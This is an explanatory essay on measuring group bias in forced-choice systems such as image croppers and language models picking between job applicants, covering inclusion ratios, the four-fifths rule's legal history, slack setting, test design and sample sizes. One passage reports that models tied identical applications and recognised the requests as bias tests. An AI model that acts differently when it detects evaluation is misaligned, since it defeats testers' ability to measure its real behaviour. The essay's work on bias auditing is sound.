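The other problem is that the verdict can depend on whether the tester compares acceptance rates or rejection rates. Two groups with exactly the same acceptance rate must also have the same rejection rate, as Charpentier (2022) points out in *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models*, but a ratio close to 1 for one rate doesn't guarantee a ratio close to 1 for the other. Suppose a very selective employer hires 0.8% of applicants from group a and 1% from group b. The selection ratio is 0.8,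 which fails at a slack of 0.2. But the employer rejects 99.2% of group a and 99% of group b, and the ratio of those rates is 0.998, which passes.

In a forced choice, the ratio test gives the same verdict whether it compares inclusion rates or exclusion rates. If the cropper includes *a* in 40 pairs and *b* in 60, it excludes *b* in 40 and *a* in 60. Dividing *b*'s exclusion rate by *a*'s therefore gives 40/60, the same as dividing *a*'s inclusion rate by *b*'s.

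Forced choices also have no cutoff score. In Charpentier's example with 24 people, the selection ratio is zero at the cutoff with the fewest errors and a third at another cutoff, although nobody's score has changed. A lender can change its ratio by moving its cutoff, but a cropper that must keep one of two people only compares their scores with each other.

A tester who runs several batches of pairs should add up the counts before computing a ratio, because averaging the batches' ratios can make the system appear to favor one person when it doesn't. Suppose the system includes a in 40% of one batch and 60% of another batch of the same size. The ratios are 0.67 and 1.5, which average 1.08, so the system appears to favor a. Over both batches together, it includes a exactly half the time.

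### Why overall selection rates hide the gap

The algebra above works only for cross-group pairs. If a tester compares the groups' overall selection rates, within-group pairs also count and make the system look closer to parity than it is.

Suppose two groups, a and b, are the same size and people are paired at random. Of 400 pairs, about 100 will contain two people from a, 100 will contain two from b, and 200 will contain one of each. If the system selects the person from a in 40% of the mixed pairs, it selects 80 people from a there and another 100 from the pairs with two people from a. That makes 180 of the 400 people in a, or 45%. For b, the total is 120 plus 100, which is 220 of 400, or 55%. The ratio of the overall rates is 45/55, or 0.82, so the system passes at a slack of 0.2. Its inclusion ratio in the mixed pairs is 0.67, which fails.

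A same-group pair always has a selection rate of 50%, which pulls both overall rates toward parity. Beutel and colleagues derived a similar result for accuracy: a ranking system's overall pairwise accuracy is a weighted sum of its accuracy within groups and its accuracy between them. For inclusion, if w is the share of a group's members who appear in mixed pairs, the group's overall selection rate is

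wp + (1 − w)/2

With equal groups and random pairing, w is one half. At a slack of 0.2, the system fails the test on overall rates only if it chooses the person from group a in fewer than 39% of mixed pairs, while it fails the pairwise test below 44.4%.

The gap is even harder to see if people mostly appear in photos with members of their own group. If a tenth of each group appears in mixed pairs, the overall rates in the example are 49% and 51%, with a ratio of 0.96. Two websites could run the same cropper and report different overall ratios because one has a larger share of mixed pairs in its photos.

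Some formulas count same-group pairs differently. Chen and colleagues define a group's win rate as the share of pairs it wins among those that contain at least one of its members. If the groups are women and men, women automatically win any pair of two women. Each photo has five female and five male versions, which make 25 mixed pairs, 10 pairs of women and 10 pairs of men. If women won 40% of the mixed pairs, their win rate would be 20 out of 35, or 57%, and the men's would be 25 out of 35, or 71%. Both groups would appear to win more than half the time, and the ratio would rise from 0.67 to 0.80. Chen and colleagues' detailed results avoid this problem because they also report a separate win rate for each of the 45 pairs of groups.

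### How argmax selection enlarges a small lead

Many systems score each option and always choose the highest-scoring one, which is known as argmax selection. The size of the lead makes no difference. A person who scores 0.51 always beats one who scores 0.49, just as a person who scores 0.99 always beats one who scores 0.01.

Suppose scores in both groups follow a normal curve with the same spread, but the average for b is 0.2 standard deviations higher. The groups overlap heavily, and about 42% of the people in b score below the average for a. Now draw one person at random from each group. The difference between their scores has an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of √2, so the person from b wins with probability

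Φ(0.2 / √2) = 0.556

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. The inclusion rates are 55.6% for b and 44.4% for a, which is the four-fifths line. An average lead that would be hard to see on a graph of the scores is therefore enough to fail the test.

Small leads also add up across groups. If b leads a by 0.15 standard deviations, and c leads b by the same amount, both comparisons have a ratio of 0.84 and pass at a slack of 0.2. But c leads a by 0.3 standard deviations, so that comparison has a ratio of 0.71 and fails. A tester who compared only neighboring groups would miss this failure.

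The effect is much stronger when the two people in a pair are alike. In random pairs, ordinary differences between people often let a strong candidate from group a outscore the candidate from group b, despite b's average lead. Matching reduces those differences without changing the lead. If ρ is the correlation between the two scores in a pair, the standard deviation of their difference falls from √2 to √(2(1 − ρ)). The table keeps b's average lead at 0.2 and changes only how closely the scores match.

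| Correlation between the two scores | a included | b included | Inclusion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random pairs) | 44.4% | 55.6% | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 42.1% | 57.9% | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 32.7% | 67.3% | 0.49 |
| 0.99 | 7.9% | 92.1% | 0.09 |
| 1 (identical apart from group) | 0% | 100% | 0 |

In the last row, the size of the lead no longer matters. A constant lead of 0.0002 would also give 100% to 0%. This complicates the case for matched pairs, which otherwise suit hiring well. A ratio near zero on matched applications shows that the system leans the same way almost every time, but not that it leans strongly. The same system might come close to parity on ordinary pairs of applicants, whose qualifications differ, but applicants from group a would still lose every time to equally qualified applicants from the other group.

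Chen and colleagues found that choices between matched people can be extreme. When they asked which person appeared to earn more, the win rates were nearly all-or-nothing in 79% of the group pairings for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 71% for GPT-5. Their procedure contributed somewhat, because they showed each pair in both orders and discarded it if the model changed its choice, which removes some close calls. Matching alone doesn't explain the result, because the same photos produced far fewer extreme win rates when they asked which person a user would feel more comfortable approaching. On that question, only 3% of the pairings for Gemini and 7% for GPT-5 were as extreme. The models leaned the same way more consistently from photo to photo when judging income than when judging comfort.

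A selection rule short of argmax can also enlarge gaps. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which fill in blanks over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The default rule in one such model, LLaDA, draws a word at random for every blank and then keeps the words that had the highest probabilities. A less likely word, such as "she" in a story about a mostly male occupation, therefore has to be drawn and then also kept. Che and colleagues estimate that this multiplies the odds of the more likely word by about 2.3. In a choice between two options, the inclusion ratio equals the odds of the less likely one, so a ratio of 0.67 would fall to 0.29, and that option's chance would fall from 40% to 22%.

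But always taking the most likely word doesn't necessarily widen the total gap much. In Qwen2.5, a conventional left-to-right model that Che and colleagues used for comparison, doing so raised the share of female protagonists only from 78.6% to 81.7%. These figures are averages over many occupations, so shifts toward women in some may have offset shifts toward men in others.

### Argmax bias and shared images

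Yee and colleagues use the term argmax bias for what happens when fixed choices of this kind spread through a social network. The saliency scores of different people in one photo usually differ only slightly, but the cropper gives the runner-up no weight. In a group photo of AI researchers, Yee and colleagues found nearly equal scores in the top and bottom halves, and using the second-highest point instead of the highest moved the crop from the bottom half to the top. Even with an exact tie, a fixed tie-breaking rule would pick the same point every time.

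Everyone who uploads the same photo therefore gets the same crop. A few photos, from popular accounts or about controversial subjects, also reach far more viewers than the rest. Yee and colleagues suggest that viewers who see only one crop may come to associate an event with the person in it and forget others who were equally important. They present this as a theory for user studies to test and leave measuring the effect to later work.

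Suppose a cropper handles 100 mixed pairs and includes each group 50 times, so its inclusion ratio is exactly 1. Ten people see each photo, except for one that is widely shared and gets 10,000 views. In that photo, the cropper kept the person from group b. Group a then gets 500 views and group b gets 10,490, so the ratio measured by views is about 0.05. If the cropper had chosen at random for each viewer, each person in the popular photo would have received about 5,000 views.

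Sharing by itself doesn't favor either group. If the popular photo had kept the person from group a, the figures would be reversed, and with a cropper at parity, views would tend to even out over enough popular photos. But few photos become that popular, so views can stay lopsided for a long time. A tester who cares most about what viewers see could weight each photo by its views, though the result would depend on a handful of photos.

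## Setting the size of the slack

The test needs some slack because even a neutral chooser rarely achieves a ratio of exactly 1, and with an odd number of pairs it can't. If a tester tosses a fair coin for each of 100 pairs, the coin will fail the test at a slack of 0.2 about 27% of the time, because one group will win 44 or fewer pairs. With 1,000 pairs, a fair coin fails at that slack about once in 2,000 attempts.

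More data therefore reduces the need for slack as protection against bad luck. But slack also determines how much real inequality the test allows, and whoever sets ε is deciding how much is acceptable. A cropper that favors group b in 55% of pairs passes at a slack of 0.2, and collecting more photos won't change how often it favors group b. Over a million mixed photos, it would leave out 50,000 more people from group a than an even split would.

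Yee and colleagues leave the size of the slack open, so testers usually take 0.2 from the four-fifths rule, which had a much more limited use in American employment regulation.

### Where the four-fifths rule comes from

The 80% figure first appeared in guidelines on employee selection that California's fair employment agency published in 1972. Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted it in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the federal guidelines, if the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group is below four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate, the agencies will "generally" regard this as evidence of adverse impact, a term close in meaning to disparate impact.

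The same paragraph allows exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap may still count as adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap might not count if it is based on "small numbers" and isn't statistically significant, or if a special recruiting program has made the pool of applicants unusual. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at the procedure's results over a longer period or in similar circumstances elsewhere.

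Suppose one employer hires 3 of 10 applicants from group a and 4 of 10 from group b. The ratio is 0.75, but one more hire from group a would have made it 1. Another employer hires 4,500 of 10,000 applicants from group a and 5,000 of 10,000 from group b. That ratio is 0.9, but chance would almost never produce such a gap, and without it 500 more people from group a might have been hired. Under the exceptions to the four-fifths rule, the agencies could ignore the first gap and pursue the second. They used the 0.8 threshold to decide which employers to examine more closely, not to separate fair hiring from unfair hiring.

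### What gets lost when software copies the rule

*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) traces how this rule of thumb for regulators became a definition in machine learning. The agencies treated a low ratio as evidence of adverse impact, but in 2015 Michael Feldman and colleagues defined a dataset as having disparate impact whenever the ratio is 0.8 or lower. Their definition covers any yes-or-no decision, not just employment decisions. It also compares a minority with the majority, rather than with whichever group has the highest rate. A company that hires 50% of minority applicants and 30% of majority applicants therefore passes, although the federal text would count that gap as evidence of adverse impact.

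A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient to win a lawsuit. As Watkins and colleagues describe the process, the person suing must first show a disparity and link it to the employer's practice. Courts give more weight to significance tests than to the four-fifths rule. The comparison population can also be disputed. For a firefighting job in Brooklyn, it could be the residents of Brooklyn or of all New York City. The employer can then defend the practice as job related and necessary for the business. If that defense succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective practice with less disparate impact.

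Fairness toolkits, software packages that calculate measures like these, go no further than the ratio. Six of the seven tools that Watkins and colleagues surveyed suggested an 80% threshold. One of the six, Aequitas, also applied the range from 0.8 to 1.25 to other measures, such as false positive rates, although the federal rule concerns only selection rates. Watkins and colleagues commend the makers of the seventh, Fairlearn, for suggesting no threshold, but they also found a data scientist who looked for one in Fairlearn and, finding none, took 80% from a rival toolkit.

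Watkins and colleagues want computer scientists to stop calling the ratio "disparate impact". A new name would prevent some legal confusion, but it wouldn't help a tester choose a threshold. The later stages of the legal process, which the ratio leaves out, matter more for that choice. To decide sensibly how large a gap to tolerate, a tester needs to know whether there is a good reason for it and whether another method would work as well with a smaller gap.

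### The rule's standing in US law

The federal government is now abandoning the four-fifths rule along with the rest of the guidelines. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to make enforcing disparate-impact rules a low priority. That December, the Justice Department removed such rules from its regulations for organizations that receive federal money.

The broadest attack came on June 9, 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the guidelines unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office gives legal opinions to the rest of the government, and Title VII is the section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. The office objects to the liability itself rather than to the 0.8 threshold, because holding employers liable for unequal results without regard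 to their likely intent pushes them to choose by race to get acceptable numbers.

Its main example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam. The department could keep the results and risk a disparate-impact claim, or discard them and deny people promotions they had earned. It discarded them, and in 2009 the Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII. The opinion also criticizes the studies that employers must produce to justify a test with an adverse impact. By its count, the guidelines class 34 items as essential documentation for a study showing that scores predict job performance.

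The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate-impact claims only as a way to uncover likely intentional discrimination. An employer would only have to show that its practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose, and common requirements such as aptitude tests would count as job related unless someone proved otherwise. The person suing would have to prove that the particular practice caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

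Three weeks later, former EEOC leaders and other practitioners, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarizes it. They point out that since 1964 Title VII has also banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of employment opportunities, so it was never only about motive. The Supreme Court has long enforced the bans on intentional discrimination and on disparate impact side by side. They think the opinion relies too heavily on Justice Scalia's separate opinion in the New Haven case, which no other justice joined, and on a recent case about congressional districts, which has little to do with hiring. They also argue that disparate-impact law is one of the few legal reasons employers have to check whether AI hiring tools create unjustified barriers.

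The former officials seem to have the better argument about job-relatedness. The statute requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job related, and a presumption in the employer's favor would relieve it of much of that burden. They are less convincing when they say the opinion identifies no evidence of pressure on employers to make race-based decisions. New Haven gave in to such pressure, though one fire department doesn't show how common the problem is.

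Other agencies have since acted on the government's new position. In July, the federal personnel office, OPM, removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations, citing the opinion. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations*, in effect since October 26, withdraws rules for federal contractors. Its heading lists the department's own copy of the guidelines among the affected parts. The EEOC planned to issue its final withdrawal in November, to take effect in January 2027. The proposal that Law360 reported on went to the White House in October, but no final rule appears to have been issued by early December.

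Title VII hasn't changed. The National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) stresses that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims after the guidelines are gone, and Husch Blackwell notes that the Justice Department's opinion doesn't bind the courts. But employers would lose the accepted method of proving that a test is job related, and it is unclear whether judges would still use that method. For this reason, SIOP, the professional society of the psychologists who design hiring tests, is among the strongest opponents of the withdrawal. SIOP (2025) urged the agencies to keep the guidelines or replace them immediately, and warns that withdrawal would expose employers to more legal challenges. Experts interviewed in Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (2026) advise employers to keep checking for adverse impact.

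New York City sets no pass mark for the ratio. Employers there that use certain automated hiring tools must publish impact ratios from a yearly independent audit. Each ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. A reader can judge a ratio of 0.78 in light of the job and the number of applicants, but the ratio alone doesn't oblige the employer to change anything.

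### Choosing a value for a forced choice

None of this legal history shows that 0.2 is the right slack for a cropper or for a language model that picks between two applicants. A slack value is easier to judge when converted into numbers of people. With an even split, each group loses 500 of every 1,000 cross-group pairs. For each number of extra losses for group a, the table shows the resulting ratio, the slack at which the system would just fail, and the combined ratio after four such stages in a row.

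| Extra losses for a per 1,000 pairs | Inclusion ratio | Slack at which the system just fails | Ratio after four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| 56 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.41 |

Someone who thinks that 50 extra losses in 1,000 would be too many shouldn't use a slack of 0.2, which permits 55.

How many losses are too many depends partly on how much each one harms the person who isn't chosen. Missing out on a job interview is usually worse than missing out on a photo preview, so hiring calls for a smaller slack if the applicants are equally qualified. If they aren't, widening the slack doesn't solve the problem. In the earlier example, where the applicant from b had the stronger claim in 60 of 100 pairs, a system that always chose correctly had a ratio of 0.67, so it would pass at a slack of 0.35. But a system that chose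 b in 60% of pairs between equally qualified applicants would have the same ratio and pass too. No slack value can separate the two systems, so the tester has to account for unequal claims before setting the slack.

A selection process with several stages is a strong reason to use a smaller slack. Suppose an applicant must win four comparisons in a row to get a job, each against someone from the other group. If the ratio is 0.8 every time, an applicant from a wins all four about 3.9% of the time and an applicant from b about 9.5%, so the combined ratio is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. A system only slightly above 0.8 at each stage would therefore pass four separate tests, even though applicants from a had less than half the chance of applicants from b. The gap would be smaller if some comparisons were within a group. If all of them are between groups, keeping the combined ratio above 0.8 requires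 a ratio above about 0.946 at each stage, which means a slack of roughly 0.05. The federal guidelines reduce this problem because they apply to the total selection process, but someone who tests a single tool may not know how many other stages there are.

Repetition matters even when the choices don't form a sequence. An applicant to 20 employers that all use the same language model meets the same bias every time, whereas the biases may cancel out if each employer uses a different tool, because some tools may favor group a and others group b. If the model's ratio is 0.8 and every choice is between one applicant from each group, an applicant from a would win about 9 of the 20 choices and an applicant from b about 11. A widely used model therefore needs a smaller slack than a tool that one employer uses once a year.

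How hard the gap is to avoid also matters. When neither person has a stronger claim, a coin toss favors neither group and takes almost no effort. If the owner of a cropper that leans toward one group has no reason to prefer it to a coin toss, it's hard to see why a tester should tolerate a gap of 11 percentage points. The last stage of a disparate-impact case rests on similar reasoning, and even the Office of Legal Counsel accepts that refusing an equally effective alternative can support an inference of discrimination.

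A wider slack is easier to defend when a neutral alternative would mean giving up a lot. In the rescue-drone case, for example, a slack value could express the compromise that Hertweck and colleagues favor by letting the chances become unequal to save more lives, but only up to a limit.

A small slack gives the system's owner a motive to reverse choices based on group membership until the ratio passes. The Office of Legal Counsel makes this complaint about the guidelines, and it applies to any pass mark. In hiring, such reversals may be illegal. The danger is smaller if the owner can use a method that ignores group membership, such as a coin toss between equally qualified applicants.

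A very small slack is easiest to justify when the tester has made the pairs equal by design. If two applications are identical except for the names, no difference in qualifications can explain a gap, so there is little reason to allow any slack beyond sampling error. A little is still useful, because with enough pairs a tester can detect a bias too small to matter. In a million pairs, a split of 50.2% to 49.8% would be clearly distinguishable from chance, though its ratio is 0.99. The guidelines' requirement that a small gap be practically as well as statistically significant helps in such cases. A fixed slack of 0.02, which allows about five extra losses per 1,000 pairs, would also let a system with that split pass.

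A looser slack wouldn't help with the near-total splits that argmax selection can produce on matched applications, since those fail even at 0.2. A tester who also wants to know how the system treats ordinary applicants needs a separate test on ordinary pairs, with its own slack.

The tester should set the slack before running the system. After seeing a ratio of 0.83, a tester can easily find reasons to prefer a slack of 0.2, which the system passes, over 0.1, which it fails.

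## Collecting pairs and telling a real gap from chance

After setting the slack, the tester has to find pairs and decide how to present them to the system. Badly designed pairs can create a gap unrelated to group membership or hide a real one, and collecting more pairs like them won't solve either problem.

### Random pairs and matched pairs

The simplest method is to draw one real person at random from each group. Yee and colleagues did this with photos of celebrities, joining each pair side by side. Random pairs show how the system treats the groups with all their existing differences. If people in group b have brighter photos, a cropper that favors brighter photos will choose them more often. The gap is real for the people in those photos, but the count alone can't show that skin color caused it.

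A tester needs matched pairs to isolate the effect of a group cue. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) created pairs of job applicants with the same education, work history, age and gender, varying only whether the name was distinctively Black or distinctively white. The language models judged each applicant separately, but a tester can build pairs for a forced choice in the same way.

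Matched pairs can look artificial to the models being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five models to rank applications that were identical except for the name and allowed ties. The models tied the applications in every set. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, so the ties don't show special caution about race. When asked what such a request was for, the models usually called it a fairness or bias test.

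To get informative rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran varied the quality of the applications too. They rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position. No single request looked like a test, but the differences in quality canceled out over the whole set. This balance is easy to lose. When they reran part of the set with new wording, the Black names were on weaker applications, which made the results seem to turn against Black applicants. The raw difference was 0.32, but it fell to 0.01 when they compared names on the same applications.

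### Position, labels and background

If the person from group a always comes first, a preference for the first position looks like a preference for a. Most language models lean toward the first applicant, so a tester should put each group first in half the pairs or run every pair in both orders. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) asked models whether the first of two sentences was more stereotypical than the second. One model said yes almost every time, so it identified the stereotypical sentence in nearly 100% of cases when that sentence came first and in 0.5% when it came second. The average, about 50%, is correct as a measure of preference but doesn't show that the model ignored the sentences, so the tester should also report the two orders separately.

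Neutral labels can cause the same problem. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) replaced men's names with "Candidate A" and women's with "Candidate B", and the models chose Candidate A slightly more often. When he alternated the labels between men and women, the gap disappeared.

Whoever runs the test also has to decide which group each person belongs to. Yee and colleagues took gender and ethnicity from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit, and converted the ethnicities to US census categories. They concede that people of the same ancestry can look very different and suggest skin tone as an alternative for photos. Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, instead used studio portraits whose subjects had stated their own race and gender. In applications, a name suggests a person's group but doesn't establish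 it. Rozado's list of 220 first names included a few, such as Jordan and Taylor, that are used by both men and women.

Random labeling errors make a system look fairer than it is. Suppose a cropper includes group a in 44% of true cross-group pairs, a ratio of 0.79, which fails at a slack of 0.2. If 10% of the people under each label belong to the other group, about 18% of the pairs contain two people from one group and another 1% have the groups reversed. The measured rate rises to 45.2% and the ratio to 0.82, so the cropper passes. If a model assigns the labels, its errors may also be more common for one group, which could push the result in either direction.

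Backgrounds matter most for croppers. Most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds, which might have made lighter skin stand out. Joining two photos can also change the outcome, because the model scores the combined image as a whole. The studio portraits all had the same lighting, clothing, expression and image size, but Prabhu and colleagues still found that changing the lighting, the background shade or the shape of the image could greatly change the results. They warn that someone could use this to produce whatever ratio they wanted. A tester should therefore choose in advance a format that resembles ordinary use, and repeat the test in a few others.

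### The name-swap design

For job applications, Rozado used a design that controls for merit and position together. The tester takes two different CVs for the same job. In the first run, CV 1 has a woman's name and CV 2 has a man's. In the second run, the tester swaps the names and changes nothing else.

A model that prefers CV 1, whether for its merits or because it comes first, picks it both times. The woman wins once and the man wins once. A model that follows the name picks the woman twice or the man twice. If the woman wins twice in a share w of the pairs and the man wins twice in a share m, women's inclusion rate is

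w + (1 − w − m)/2 = 1/2 + (w − m)/2

The excess over 50% is therefore half the net share of pairs that the cue decides. Suppose that out of 500 pairs, women win twice in 75, men win twice in 25, and each wins once in the other 400. Women then win 550 of the 1,000 choices, or 55%. That is five points over 50%, half the net share of 10% (75 minus 25, out of 500).

That share is a net figure. If women had won twice in 150 pairs and men in 100, the rate would still be 55%, but the names would have mattered much more often. Some double wins may also be due to chance. If a model answered at random, one group or the other would win twice in about half of all pairs, but each group would do so about equally often, so the net share would be close to zero.

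CV 1 comes first in both runs, so the results can't separate the effect of merit from that of position. Two more runs with the CVs in reverse order would separate them. Photos are harder to test this way because two people's races can't be swapped as easily as their names, though editing their faces comes close.

### Counting refusals and ties

Rozado discarded about 0.4% of the responses, mostly because the model refused to choose or named someone who wasn't a candidate. Discarding so few can change the inclusion rate by at most about half a percentage point. In a name-swap test, though, discarding only one run of a pair unbalances the design, so the tester should drop the other run too.

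When a system often includes neither person, the result depends on how the tester counts those failures. Google's cropper centered on the blank space between the two faces in 17–22% of the images that Prabhu and colleagues gave it. In 500 images of a Black man and a Black woman, it kept the man in 294, the woman in 120 and neither in 86. The inclusion ratio is 0.41 if the tester drops the 86 and 0.48 if the tester splits them evenly. The choice can also change whether a system passes the test. If a system includes a in 300 of 1,000 pairs, b in 400 and neither in 300, the ratio is 0.75 without the failures and 0.82 with an even split.

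The best way to handle refusals is to do what the model's users do. If a recruiter who gets a refusal repeats the request until the model names someone, the tester should do the same. If the recruiter tosses a coin, the tester should split the refusals evenly between the two people. Either way, the tester should report the number of refusals, because they can conceal a preference. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, on questions whose text didn't contain the answer. It declined to choose 99.5% of the time. But when they asked whether a judge or a line cook spoke proper English, it gave a probability of 0.64 to declining, 0.36 to the judge and 0 to the cook. Without the option to decline, Jev would probably pick the judge every time.

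The test can either force a choice or allow ties. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, compared résumés containing cues to ethnic background with versions that left out the section carrying the cues. When they forbade ties, they got a selection ratio of 0.39. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models tied at least 94% of the pairs. They call the 0.39 spurious because the models mostly picked whichever résumé came first and also preferred résumés with the extra section. Vohra and Ravikiran always allowed ties, arguing that a forced ranking of identical applications is arbitrary except for the effect of position.

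A forced choice can be arbitrary, which is a good reason not to read it as the model's considered opinion. But a recruiter who demands one name will get an arbitrary answer too, and applicants have reason to care if such answers favor one group. A test of a model that must pick one applicant should therefore forbid ties, provided that it balances the order in which applicants appear and gives both the same sections.

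Running both orders can produce another kind of tie, in which the model's choice changes with the order. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) keeps a preference only if both orders agree and otherwise assigns the win at random. Some testers discard the pair instead. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, a wins in both orders 50 times, b wins in both orders 150 times, and position decides the other 800. Discarding those 800 gives a ratio of 50/150, or 0.33. If all 2,000 choices are counted, a wins 900 and b wins 1,100, for a ratio of 0.82. If the order in real use is arbitrary, 0.82 is the ratio applicants face. Random assignment gives the same ratio on average but adds noise for no benefit.

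### How many pairs to collect

Even well-designed pairs are only a sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger unseen set, and a tester can think of pairs in the same way. For n independent pairs and an inclusion rate of p, the 95% margin is about

1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

If the tester repeated the exercise many times with new pairs, the measured rate plus or minus this margin would contain the true rate about 95% of the time. The table gives the margin for an even split and the ratios that a neutral chooser would usually produce.

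| Pairs | 95% margin | Usual range of the ratio for a neutral chooser |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 0.67 to 1.49 |
| 200 | 6.9 points | 0.76 to 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 0.88 to 1.13 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point | 0.96 to 1.04 |

A tester should also ask how likely the test is to detect a gap that exists. This probability is called power, and 80% is a common target. To tell a true rate p from 50% with that power, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the tester needs about

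(1.96 + 0.84)² p(1 − p) / d²

pairs, where d is the distance from 50%. The 0.84 comes from the 80% target. At a slack of 0.2, the system fails at 44.4%, so d is 0.056 and the answer is about 630 pairs. With only 200 pairs, the tester would miss a gap of that size about two times out of three. Halving the distance quadruples the number, so smaller slacks are expensive to test. A system at the boundary for a slack of 0.1 takes about 2,800 pairs to tell from 50%, and one at the boundary for 0.05 takes about 12,000.

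In a name-swap test, the unit is the pair of runs, not the single choice. Gao and colleagues use McNemar's test, which ignores pairs in which both people get the same decision because those say nothing about the gap. In a name-swap test, the uninformative pairs are the ones that split. If one group wins twice in B pairs and the other in C, the statistic is

(|B − C| − 1)² / (B + C)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With 75 and 25 double wins, it is 24. The margin also changes. Treating the 1,000 choices in that example as independent gives 3.1 points, while treating the 500 pairs as the units gives 1.9, because most pairs split and the split pairs add little noise.

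Asking a language model about the same pair several times averages out the randomness in its answers, but it doesn't add pairs. In one of Miller's examples, repetition can remove at most two-thirds of the variance. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, just to get steadier results. Suppose b's chance of winning is spread evenly across pairs from one third to certainty. Then b wins 67% of the time at the normal temperature, but 75% at zero, where the model always picks the more likely option. The tester should use the same temperature that the system's users will have.

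### Three different verdicts

A tester may want to answer one of three questions, and people often treat an answer to one as an answer to another. To show that the inclusion rate differs from 50%, the tester needs a 95% interval that excludes 50%. To check whether the measured ratio is at or below the slack line, the tester only has to compare it with 1 − ε. To show that the true ratio is within the slack, the tester needs the whole interval to lie inside the permitted range, which runs from 44.4% to 55.6% at a slack of 0.2.

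The table applies all three to invented results.

| Pairs | a included | 95% interval for a's rate | Ratio | Differs from 50%? | At or below 0.8? | Shown to be within the slack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 26.4% to 53.6% | 0.67 | no | yes | no |
| 1,000 | 460 | 42.9% to 49.1% | 0.85 | yes | no | no |
| 10,000 | 4,950 | 48.5% to 50.5% | 0.98 | no | no | yes |
| 100 | 50 | 40.2% to 59.8% | 1.00 | no | no | no |

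With 50 pairs, the gap is large enough to fail the test but could easily be due to chance. With 1,000, the gap is statistically significant but small enough to pass. With 10,000, the tester can conclude that any gap is well within the slack. The last system has a perfect ratio, but with only 100 pairs the tester can't rule out a true rate of 41%, which would fail. Even if the split were exactly equal, the tester would need about 310 pairs to show that the system is within a slack of 0.2.

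A result that isn't significant is therefore weak evidence of fairness unless the interval is narrow. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models ranked one minority group 0.067 positions lower. Vohra and Ravikiran's first estimate for hiring was too imprecise to rule out a penalty of that size, so they set 0.067 as the margin, collected more hiring rankings, and could then rule out a penalty larger than 0.052 positions. They had no extra data for lending or medical triage, and they acknowledge that a penalty of 0.067 remains possible there. They also planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings to test their method. It recovered a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 but couldn't reliably tell a gap of 0.10 from zero.

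The evidence needed depends on the claim. Someone who accuses a system of failing should show that the whole interval lies beyond the slack line, and an owner who advertises it as fair should show that the whole interval lies within the slack. When the interval straddles the line, the measured ratio still gives a provisional pass or fail, but it is better to collect more pairs. Because courts prefer significance tests, as Watkins and colleagues describe, they mostly start with whether the system has been shown to fail.

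### When the same people appear in many pairs

The simple margin is only valid if each pair brings new information, which isn't the case when the tester reuses people. Yee and colleagues drew 10,000 pairs for each comparison, but their smallest group had only 213 photos, so each photo in it appeared about 47 times. Their margin of one point is correct for their claim, which is about that dataset. It is too narrow for a claim about people in general, because a few unusually eye-catching photos could win dozens of pairs each, and another set of 213 people might not include any.

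The difference can be large. Suppose each group has 200 photos, the cropper gives each photo a fixed score, and the scores are distributed alike in both groups. A person's chance of beating a random opponent then varies evenly from 0 to 1, which has a variance of 1/12. With m people in one group and n in the other, the standard error from the choice of people is about

√(1/(12m) + 1/(12n))

For two groups of 200, this gives a margin of 5.7 points, compared with 1.0 from the simple formula for 10,000 pairs. Running all 40,000 possible pairs would hardly narrow it. Reusing people across pairs helps a little, since using each person only once would leave 200 pairs and a margin of 6.9 points. Reducing the margin to one point would require more people.

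The usual correction is to resample people instead of pairs, a form of bootstrapping:

1. Draw 200 people at random from group a's 200, putting each back after the draw, so that some come up twice and others not at all. Do the same for group b.
2. Recompute the inclusion rate over the pairs that these people form, giving a pair extra weight if one of its people came up more than once.
3. Repeat this a couple of thousand times and take the middle 95% of the rates as the interval.

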